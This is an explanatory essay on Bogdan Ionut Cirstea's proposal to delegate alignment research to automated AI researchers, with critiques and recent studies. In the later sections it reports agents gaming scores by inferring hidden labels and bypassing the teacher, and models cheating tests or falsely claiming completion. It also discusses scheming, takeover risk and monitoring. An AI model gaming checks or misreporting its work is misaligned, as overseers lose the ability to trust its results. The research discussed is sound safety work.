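# Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's case for automating alignment research with language models

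## Who Cirstea is and what he proposes

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea is an independent researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Since 2023 he has argued, mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, that AI systems close to today's language models can safely do most of the field's experimental research. People could then leave those systems to work on the harder problem of how to safely build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. In a recent, undated comment, Cirstea proposed this as an alternative to aligning superintelligence "directly". Developers would first build aligned AI safety researchers of about human level and then "mostly defer the rest" to them, since they would probably far outnumber human researchers and cost less to run.

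Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Cirstea mostly means prosaic alignment, which assumes that companies will build advanced AI with methods like today's. If they do, researchers can learn something about later models by experimenting on current ones. For example, they can train a language model into a bad habit, such as flattering its users, then try several ways of training the habit out and see which lasts. Capabilities research aims to make systems more able rather than safer, but the daily work is much the same, since both involve writing code, training models and reading the results. Cirstea therefore expects tests of how well AI does machine learning research in general to be "a very decent proxy" for when it could take over large parts of prosaic safety research, as he wrote in a comment collected in *All of Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's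 Comments + Replies*.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and writes up alignment research with little human help. This was still a plan in 2023, but by 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner had reported working examples in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents devise training methods and data to correct failings in a model such as deception, flattery and openness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and public benchmarks are used to measure the results. This work is still considerably narrower than what Cirstea wants to automate.

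### The plan he started from

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher to work on these problems, check that the system was aligned, and then use a great deal of computing power to run it at scale.

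Cirstea took this as a "potential blueprint" for *How promising is automating alignment research?*, the project proposal he wrote in November 2023. At the time, he knew of no other public plan of this kind with serious resources behind it. He named Leike among his influences, along with Ajeya Cotra and Lukas Finnveden, who had also written on the subject.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, less than a year into its planned four. Cirstea kept making the case for automating alignment research, and other researchers continued the work. Chen and colleagues did theirs in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

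### Training and career

Cirstea worked in machine learning before he moved to AI safety. His 2018 doctoral thesis was on handwriting recognition using deep neural networks and quantum computing, according to *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea*, an author page in a database of computer science publications. His papers from around that time are about recognising digits and characters and transcribing historical Spanish manuscripts.

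In his 2023 proposal, Cirstea lists, besides the PhD, a postdoc in machine learning, about a year of full-time alignment research, a couple of years of part-time alignment research, and about two and a half years of part-time work bringing new people into the field. He had led discussions for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and at safety bootcamps. He thanks participants of three such camps, in France, Germany and Switzerland, for their comments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to avoid the worst outcomes of advanced AI, funded him during most of the work that led to the proposal. By the time he wrote it, he was independent and preparing to apply for grants.

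On the Foresight Institute's page *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea*, he describes two interests, the promise of automating alignment and "the intersection of deep learning, neuroscience and AI alignment". His publications show some evidence of the second interest, but not much. In 2022 he was an author of a review of theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and preference learning, which covered cognitive science, neuroscience and AI, and of an editorial on theory of mind in humans and machines. None of his nine titles in the database suggests that he ran a brain experiment himself. His one listed paper on language models, from 2023, is about how reinforcement learning affects the features they rely on.

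### The literature review

Cirstea proposed a literature review for the 2024 AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which volunteers join a research lead on a fixed-term project. He explicitly excluded experiments. He wanted to know how feasible and how safe it is to automate alignment research with systems like large language models. As far as he could tell, hardly anyone had brought the evidence together, especially across disciplines.

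In a footnote, Cirstea explains why reading published work could be enough. He argues that the sooner automation becomes possible, the more the systems doing it will resemble present ones, and the more likely published results are to apply to them. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the value of the whole review depend on short timelines and on methods not changing much before then.

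He gave his future team a list of questions. How much time will pass between the first automated alignment researchers and a serious risk of catastrophe from misuse? Will automated alignment research come before or after automated capabilities research? How hard is it to align roughly human-level systems, and how human-like are current ones? For each question he suggested literature to search, from scaling laws (how models improve with size and data) to the governance of computing power. He hoped for at least four people, each working twenty hours a week. He acknowledged that the project could fail because the team might miss a crucial consideration or see it too late, or because language models might soon digest papers well enough to make a human team unnecessary.

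The proposal relies on a set of slides for its case for the whole approach and its forecasts of extinction risk. Cirstea repeatedly refers the reader to these slides, which he describes as mostly about reasons for optimism.

The review came out as three blog posts between February and the spring of 2024. Fifteen people besides Cirstea took part, some from the camp and some from two mentoring programmes, MARS and SPAR.

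Vassil Tashev wrote the first, *Paper review*, which GreaterWrong's *AI Safety Camp* listing dates to 29 February. He examined an experiment by Peter Hase and colleagues on whether a model that learns only from easy questions can answer hard ones. It largely can. In models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, training on easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the gain from training on hard ones. That matters for automation because people may be able to supply answers only to the easier questions in a field. Tashev cautioned that a model may have seen the hard questions before, citing evidence that about 29% of the questions in two of the test sets, ARC and MMLU, also appear in Common Crawl, a web archive commonly used in training. Performance also began to fall once the gap between easy and hard questions grew wide enough.

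In *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, another member of the team reviewed the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment group, published in December 2023. OpenAI's researchers had trained a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a system smarter than they are. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 and correctly answered some questions that its supervisor had got wrong. The reviewer did not find these results promising on their own but valued the paper for turning a distant problem into one that people can test now. The post is strongest when it discusses the method's weak spot. Once a model works on questions to which nobody knows the answer, its users must take a "leap of faith" that it is telling the truth, and a capable model could be expected to notice when this happens. The reviewer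 also describes Cirstea's test of whether automation is promising. It looks very promising if five hundred scientists could solve alignment given ten thousand years, because automation supplies time, but much less promising if the solution is beyond human comprehension.

Alfie Lamerton, a MARS student whom Cirstea supervised, wrote the last post, *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. On one account, the model only recognises a task it already met in training. On another, it runs something like a training procedure internally, which adds a second learning process to worry about, perhaps with a different goal. Lamerton concluded that automated researchers would be easier to align if the first account were true, but that the evidence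 did not settle the matter and the two accounts may describe the same thing at different levels.

These are competent student reviews of three narrow parts of the subject. None of them answers the question in the project's title, and they don't include the joint write-up that Cirstea had planned as the last step.

### Slides, money and an organisation

In 2024 Cirstea made a short presentation called *Towards automated AI safety research*. New work on automating alignment and on task horizons (the length of task an AI system can complete) prompted him to link to it again in 2025. He said the presentation "stands up pretty well" and that fewer people had probably seen it than should have.

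By then Cirstea was thinking less about whether to automate safety research and more about who would pay for it. He wrote that safety researchers could learn most of the technique from people automating capabilities research and other sciences. But they lacked hands-on experience and the infrastructure to run automated safety research at scale, and he thought the main obstacle to both was funders' capacity. He had earlier called funders' spending on AI risk "far too conservative" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many donors to AI safety discuss their plans. He thought the field could probably use more than $300 million a year, and that automated safety research could absorb some of it. Some people want AI companies to commit in advance to safety measures that they would take if certain evidence appeared. In a later comment, which he labelled a rant, Cirstea asked why these people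 don't ask funders to commit to faster spending in the same way. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the two cases differ because a company may be building something that could kill everyone, while a funder who errs mostly wastes its own money.

When Cirstea described the funding bottleneck, Jacques Thibodeau, another independent safety researcher, answered that he would find a way. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that many human-designed safety procedures are ready to be automated, but that current models probably can't manage research as a whole, including coming up with ideas. In a reply to that post, Thibodeau wrote that he, Cirstea and Ronak Mehta had been pushing for this kind of work, for instance by building an organisation around it and raising money early so that the tools would be ready when better models came. He wanted the work done outside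 the big AI companies, which he thought would be less willing to help with other people's research agendas. He thought the infrastructure alone could take more than two years.

An organisation called Coordinal Research did follow. In its funding proposal, Jacques Thibodeau described a workflow tool that helps researchers turn an idea into a specified project. He also described an automated system that takes a research plan, surveys the background, writes the software, evaluates the results and drafts a report, for roughly $100 per project. The team section names only Mehta and Thibodeau, and the proposal lists no post for Cirstea, so he seems to have been an advocate and early ally. Money was tight, as Cirstea had said. The group raised a first $10,000, but the Long-Term Future Fund, a common grant-maker in the field, turned it down because it had applied as a for-profit company. It reorganised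 as a non-profit and found enough money elsewhere for six months.

### How he publishes

Cirstea's full case is hard to find in one place. An archive of his posts shows twenty entries between 11 June 2023 and 11 May 2024. Seventeen are labelled "[Linkpost]", meaning they point to someone else's work, usually a paper. Of the other three, one is a jointly written report on a project about moral reasoning in language models, one announces the camp project, and one is his "shortform", a running thread for brief remarks. Half of the twenty drew no comments. Much of the thinking took place in the shortform, which drew 81.

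Even the camp announcement, *AISC project*, was a single line linking to a document. The only commenter advised him to put some of the content in the post, because most people do not click through.

The linkposts are useful partly because roughly half of them compare neural networks with human brains or human concepts, a literature that few people in AI safety follow. Others cover deception in language models or the theory of image generators. Cirstea also shares news quickly, including the first machine-written paper to pass peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference and, more recently, a statement that one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6-Sol, had trained another on its own after the initial training stage. He suggests sources in comments on other people's posts as well. He gave one author on the Effective Altruism Forum a list numbered to match the paragraphs of the post,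 warning that the selection was "heavily biased" towards his own thinking.

That same list shows the drawback. After a few links on the similarity between human and machine representations of language, it includes the claim that outer alignment (giving a system the right goal in the first place) "will likely be solved by default" for language models. Many people in the field would want a long paper on that point, but the list covers it in half a line.

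Cirstea does not always read papers before commenting on them, though he says so when he hasn't. Under one technical post, he admitted he had read the post but not the paper behind it, and asked a sensible question about how much data the result would need. In another thread, he defended an interpretation of a paper he was still reading. Contrary evidence tends to come from others. Below his link to the machine-written paper, a commenter called the work very low quality and explained that the code did not compute the quantity described in the text. When Cirstea called a pessimistic reading of some interpretability results "a bit odd" and linked to a post in support, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq replied that he could not see how the post was relevant.

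Cirstea keeps putting off the longer treatment. One of the most serious objections to his plan is that some alignment work is hard to check, and success on the work that can be checked may not carry over to it. In a recent comment, Cirstea disagreed, listed in one sentence some ways to get from one kind of work to the other, and said he might write more later.

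## The argument for delegating alignment to AI researchers

Cirstea has given his reasons for delegation in scattered remarks, many of them in *How promising is automating alignment research?*, but they fit together into a single argument. Call it the delegation argument. It has four steps:

1. The sooner AI can automate alignment research, the more the systems that do it will resemble today's language models.
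2. Systems like today's are fairly easy to align, and companies have commercial reasons to align them.
3. Once one such system can do the research, developers can run a great many copies, which together supply far more labour than the human field ever has.
4. That labour is enough to work out how to align much stronger systems, including superintelligence.

The first step depends, as Cirstea's literature review did, on short timelines and stable methods. His claim about the second is modest. He wrote of the "apparent relative ease of (even if non-robustly) aligning" current systems, so he needs them to behave well for some months under supervision, but doesn't need a guarantee that they will do so under every pressure. He expects companies to pay for much of this work because they want their models to be helpful. But customers also pay for models that please them, and a research assistant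 that reports a failed experiment as a success is worse than having no assistant.

Labour on the scale Cirstea describes requires enough chips, and research that can be divided among many workers. It also requires time, and he wants at least a few months between the first fully automated researchers of about human level and a significant chance of catastrophe. The last step of the argument relies on the strongest assumptions, which are that a shortage of research is what stands in the way of alignment and that somebody can tell when the research has succeeded.

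The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a general reason to prefer delegating alignment research to AI. He uses Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the remaining work. Building an MVP first may also succeed where building an aligned superintelligence directly would fail. This is a good argument for trying to build an MVP first, though it doesn't show that either approach would work.

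Carlsmith also separates having such a system from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. A company could have excellent AI researchers and still have people check their work. Cirstea goes further, writing that an aligned human-level researcher in principle "allows for fully delegating the problem of aligning superintelligence".

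### How much labour the copies could supply

Cirstea expected success to yield "the equivalent of millions of person-years of alignment research" within a couple of months. At the low end, one million person-years in two months would require six million researcher-equivalents working human hours in parallel. Roughly 1.4 million copies would be enough if they ran day and night, because a person works about 2,000 hours a year and two months contain about 1,460 hours.

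For the supply of AI labor, Cirstea quotes an estimate from Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) that the world will always be able to produce at least 23 million tokens (words or parts of words) per second from any model it has enough computing power to train. Finnveden started from the roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations per second that the world's AI chips could then perform, and supposed that a quarter of this, 10²¹, went to AI of about human level. Training a model takes about 3kmp² operations, where p is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), m is the number of training tokens per parameter, which he took as 20, and k is the number of operations per parameter for each token, which he took as 4. In a year, that quarter of the chips could perform 3 × 10²⁸ operations, enough to train a model with about 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters.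 The trained model needs kp operations, or about 4.5 × 10¹³, to write each token, so the same chips can produce about 23 million tokens per second.

The estimate depends on how many tokens match one second of a researcher's work. If it takes one token, the world could run the equivalent of 23 million researchers, nearly four times the six million. If it takes ten, the world could run the equivalent of 2.3 million, which is too few if they work only office hours but enough if they run around the clock.

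The capacity to run language models has grown a great deal since 2023. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second if they ran a large open Chinese model like Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for the very long prompts that agents tend to need. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

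Ten tokens per second of research was probably too generous, however. In December 2024 Cirstea passed on a report that the leading agent on a version of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, used around 8 million tokens per problem. If a programmer needs an hour for such a bug, that is more than 2,000 tokens for each second of human work. Many of those may be tokens that the agent reads, which cost less than the ones it writes, and models have improved since. Even so, the rate makes an enormous difference to how many researchers the chips could replace:

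| World capacity, tokens per second | At 1 token per researcher-second | At 10 | At 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million (Finnveden) | 23 million | 2.3 million | 11,500 |
| 500 million (Epoch AI, long prompts) | 500 million | 50 million | 250,000 |
| 20 billion (Epoch AI, short prompts) | 20 billion | 2 billion | 10 million |

Cirstea's figure is possible on today's hardware, but only with a large share of the world's best chips and either efficient researchers or short prompts. Other customers also use those chips, and Epoch AI estimated demand for tokens at between 200 million and 4 billion per second, growing about tenfold a year.

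Work that has to be done in sequence sets a tighter limit. Finnveden doubted that anyone could divide research well enough to use 23 million models in parallel. He guessed that a future model might write about 50 tokens per second, which would turn the 23 million into roughly 500,000 separate streams. In two months, one stream would write about 260 million tokens. That equals a little over three and a half years of one person's working time at ten tokens per researcher-second, but less than a week at 2,000. More copies don't speed up reasoning in which each step depends on the previous one, or shorten an experiment that takes a month to run.

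Cirstea tests whether automation is promising by asking if five hundred scientists could solve alignment in ten thousand years. That is five million person-years, the same order of magnitude as his forecast. But the scientists would have ten thousand years to find their mistakes and start again, while the AI copies would have only a couple of months.

### What the extinction forecast measures

In the 2023 proposal, Cirstea cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to show how much success could reduce the risk of human extinction. On 10 November 2023, forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, and at 3% if OpenAI announced by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Cirstea concluded that, if one took the prediction at face value, automating alignment research was probably one of the most effective projects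 for reducing the risk.

The drop from 10% to 3% doesn't measure what the plan would achieve, because an announcement is also evidence about the world, such as how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, and the risk of extinction is 3% if it is easy and 17% if it is hard. The overall risk is then 10%. If OpenAI could announce success only in the easy case, the forecast after an announcement would be 3%, even if its research had made no difference. The question also doesn't specify how OpenAI would have solved the problem or whether the announcement would be true. An estimate of the plan's effect would have to compare the same world with and without the plan.

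### Whether a useful system is already dangerous

A more basic objection is that no system can be both safe and useful enough. Mikhail Samin (2023) argued this in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a response to an optimistic essay. He wrote that aligning superhuman AI takes a certain amount of hard, high-level thought, and that he would count any system that can produce that much in a short time as superhuman itself. Making that system safe is then the original problem again. He expected weaker systems to be easy to shape with rewards, so he took their good behaviour as weak evidence about stronger ones.

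In a footnote, Samin argued that the abundant labour that makes delegation attractive could also make it dangerous. Once a developer has trained a human-level system, it can run many copies at once, and together they may amount to a superhuman system.

The comments under Samin's post contain a sharper version of the objection: a specialised AI could prove theorems for alignment researchers but could not do the hardest kind of human thinking, and any AI that could do enough of it to matter would be "smart enough to be dangerous". On this view, making such an AI safe would also take at least as many hours of hard thought as the AI saved.

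Cirstea called the claim about hours "obviously ridiculously overconfident". He replied that checking work often takes less time than producing it, and gave peer review of alignment research as an example. He asked whether GPT-4 counted as specialised or as dangerous, and what was the easiest task that would change the objector's mind if a harmless language model could do it. He also thought the bar for a useful contribution was low, since so few people had worked on aligning superintelligence.

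Cirstea thought a company that used systems of about human level only internally, and only for alignment research, could "relatively easily" push the risk of a takeover far below 0.1% for at least some months. The company would test the systems for dangerous abilities, attack them to find their weaknesses, train them to unlearn skills such as hacking, and make them write out intermediate steps for a monitor to read.

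Samin and Cirstea both overstate their cases. Samin's argument relies heavily on his definition. One commenter objected that this definition makes every step towards a solution as hard as the whole, when each lemma in a long proof is easier than the theorem. AI agents have since done useful alignment work on problems with measurable answers without taking over. Peer review is a weak example for Cirstea because, as Carlsmith points out, human researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Cirstea also supports his 0.1% figure with only a list of precautions and no calculation.

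Carlsmith's essay gives some support to Cirstea's case on timing. Carlsmith argues that an AI able to seize control would probably also be able to do alignment research at the level of top experts, so somebody will probably have systems capable of this research for some period before any loss of control. How long that period would last, and whether anyone could safely get the systems to do the research, remain open questions.

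Another reason for hope, according to Finnveden, is that people can follow most of the individual steps if AI first matches human researchers through sheer quantity of mediocre thinking. He later conceded that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, might weaken part of this argument, because its developers had perhaps trained its whole reasoning process to get results.

Cirstea's estimate of the overall danger rose from about 5% in 2023 to "more like 20%" in November 2024, probably in part because he was counting more outcomes. He explained that the earlier figure had probably covered only extinction, while the new one included outcomes such as permanent totalitarianism and suffering on a vast scale. He had become slightly more optimistic about the technical side, since systems had grown more useful for safety research without showing very dangerous abilities. His uncertainty came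 from governance. If that is right, much of the danger he sees lies in what people decide to do with powerful AI, which technical alignment research can do little about. His doubt that countries will agree to a long pause is one of his reasons for working on automated safety research, along with short timelines and personal fit.

### Honest researchers, wrong conclusions

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan can fail even if the AI researchers are not scheming (secretly pursuing aims their developers never intended). Its four authors, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe a programme much like Cirstea's that runs in generations. Each generation of AI agents works with people to align the next and to estimate the probability that the new agents are scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the new agents join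 the workforce and help to assess their own successors.

Making that estimate involves hard-to-check tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement may be systematically wrong. One such task is interpreting experiments. Researchers cannot safely test a possibly hostile superintelligence by putting it in charge of something important, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberately planted faults. They must then judge how much they can infer about the real system from the results. This problem is smaller in capabilities research, because the property developers want is usually easy to measure.

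Another is adding up the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each indicate the next agent is safe, but that all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Even if each paper is sound within its stated assumptions, the combined evidence could mislead. In an invented example, if each paper had a 30% chance of clearing a scheming agent by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all ten doing so would be about six in a million. But if there were a 10% chance that the shared theory was wrong, and all ten papers failed when it was, that chance would be at least one in ten.

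People make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file with "scheming test" in its name, and so alert the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can write far more than anyone has time to read.

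Their evidence from current models is suggestive rather than direct. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, but the authors worry that the same habits will continue on tasks where people can't. Scientists normally correct such errors eventually. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. But a developer that wrongly declares a superintelligence safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

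Carlsmith sees the same difficulty but is more hopeful. He distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. We usually have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right, which makes up for much that we can't check in the work itself. We have less evidence of this for an AI. He thinks much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, while evaluating conceptual research depends mostly on people thinking hard about it, which is a weaker check. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to study oversight, how training carries over to new tasks, and ways of detecting scheming. The results would then help automate the rest. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this, but that failure is also quite plausible.

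Cirstea had already expressed a similar hope in the exchange under Samin's post. He expected automated researchers to solve many problems "very safely", including how to supervise AI on work that people can't easily judge unaided (scalable oversight). He gave RLAIF, which trains a model on feedback from an AI instead of from people, as an early example.

Bowkis and colleagues consider scalable oversight an unsolved problem. An AI grader would catch many mistakes, but one built from the same model as the author may well share the author's mistakes, and people would have to judge the grader on tasks where their judgement is poor. Existing schemes for breaking a hard question into easier ones, such as having two AIs debate it before a human judge, have no good way to combine correlated answers.

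Weak-to-strong training leaves a similar gap. OpenAI's experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that the stronger model had outdone its teacher. Researchers at Anthropic have written that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision "would unlock bootstrapping" on problems that nobody can grade by their outcome. A general solution is a lot to require, however. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) includes a warning that its results, all on failures that benchmarks or auditing tools can score, may not extend to open-ended research.

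Carlsmith also mentions enhancing human researchers, for instance through whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). Emulated researchers might have human-like values by default, which would remove part of the difficulty. But he fears that this would take too long unless companies slowed down a great deal, and Cirstea is not counting on such a slowdown.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could begin to answer this question. Researchers could train a model on easier tasks with known answers, then test whether its judgement also improves on completed research projects that are too recent to be in its training data. They could also ask non-experts to supervise work that experts can grade. If the skill carried over, that would be direct evidence for Cirstea's hope, at least for problems that people have been able to solve.

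## Whether AI can do the research, and whether safety work speeds up first

Delegation only makes sense if AI can do research, and when Cirstea wrote his proposal in 2023 there was little evidence that it could. The next year the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, which used language models to take a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. A later version wrote the peer-reviewed workshop paper that Cirstea linked to in 2025.

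The paper was slight. The system had trained a small, old-fashioned neural network to do sums such as 1+2 and 3*5, with an added penalty meant to help it combine simple operations into complex ones. The code did not compute this penalty as described. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sakana's team picked three of 256 candidate papers by hand, because language models were unreliable judges. The workshop accepted one of the three.

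### Research taste

Picking three papers out of 256 takes what researchers call taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. In an undated comment, Cirstea cites three studies as evidence that models then about a year old already had it. He thinks that, with reasonable tools or extra training, these models were "roughly in the range of a PhD student from a top institution" in machine learning, if not higher.

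In the earliest of the three, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-processing researchers, most of them PhD students, to write one project idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of the same topics, discarded the roughly 95% that were duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI ideas in the same style to hide their origin, and 79 researchers reviewed them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

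The same group then had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly chosen idea (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
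|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's scores fell significantly further on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but that final difference is not statistically significant when the analysis uses one average score per idea.

This is weak support for Cirstea. With so few projects, the final scores are consistent with the AI's ideas being as good as the human ones, but also with their being a good deal worse. The agent was clearly better at writing ideas that impressed reviewers than ideas that worked. The reviewers' initial scores were mostly poor predictors of the final scores, and the AI ideas that had looked most exciting tended to end up among the less exciting ones.

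His best evidence on taste comes from Wen and colleagues. Their system reads descriptions of two methods, for instance two ways of jailbreaking a model, and predicts which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past pairs and let it search older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs it was right 77% of the time, while frontier models without this training did about as well as chance. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 64.4% right, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts.

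Cirstea's comparison therefore holds for this kind of choice, largely because the experts, who spent about nine minutes on each pair, did no better than chance. The choice is only one part of taste, since somebody has already picked the problem, the two methods and the measure of success. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small, specially trained models can equal or beat frontier ones at a similar task, but doesn't yet show that the forecasts help anyone choose better projects.

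### Two studies at Anthropic

By 2026 there was more direct evidence. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers. The agents proposed ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

(trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

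If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a task of predicting which chat reply people preferred. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents had far more working time than the two researchers and could submit answers for scoring without limit, but the margin is still very large.

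The results carried over unevenly to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels with the strong model's own guesses. It gained half a point, within the noise, because the model's guesses on that data were too weak to correct much.

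The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. Others ran code they were supposed to judge by reading, or worked out the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

As in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers could measure all this only because they already had the correct answers. Anthropic warned against calling the agents "general-purpose alignment scientists", but suggested that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. If so, Cirstea's claim about PhD students matters less than it seems, at least where a training run takes under two hours and ends in a clear score.

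In August, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip. The score was again the share of a gap closed, but here the gap was between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark didn't improve.

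The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always held in simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. But the 85% averages the winning methods of several runs, each picked from a long series of attempts, while the 20% averages ideas that the researchers never got to test and revise. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. A fairer sign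 of the agents' ability is that 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

The methods may have damaged other abilities more than the headline result suggests. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed the check for such losses because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

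Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is far better than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4. However, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, which had been an independent check in the experiments on small models. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. The approach also cannot address failures that are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them.

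### Which research speeds up first

In a comment written after April 2026, Cirstea said that published results were already stronger for automated safety research than for automated capabilities research. He cited the weak-to-strong study and another in which AI agents found better attacks on language models. He thought this was because safety experiments often need much less computing power (some interpretability experiments cost about a dollar), so agents can try more ideas for the same money.

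Published results don't reliably show which kind of research is ahead, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their capabilities methods secret. Cirstea passed on a statement about GPT-5.6-Sol training another model, which suggests that OpenAI has automated some of this work internally. An agent that can train a model to score better on honesty tests can probably also train one to score better on coding tests.

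Jan Wehner came to the opposite conclusion from Cirstea, using a simple scoring model. He rated five fields of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI could speed up more easily. The ratings combine his judgement with that of three chatbots, and he calls the result highly uncertain.

| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Safety average | Capabilities average |
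|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.88 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 7.88 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Little risk from scheming | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.88 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Weighted average | | 5.53 | 5.21 | 6.45 |

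The weighted average for interpretability is (1.0 × 7.62 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 3.88) ÷ 8.6, where 8.6 is the sum of the weights.

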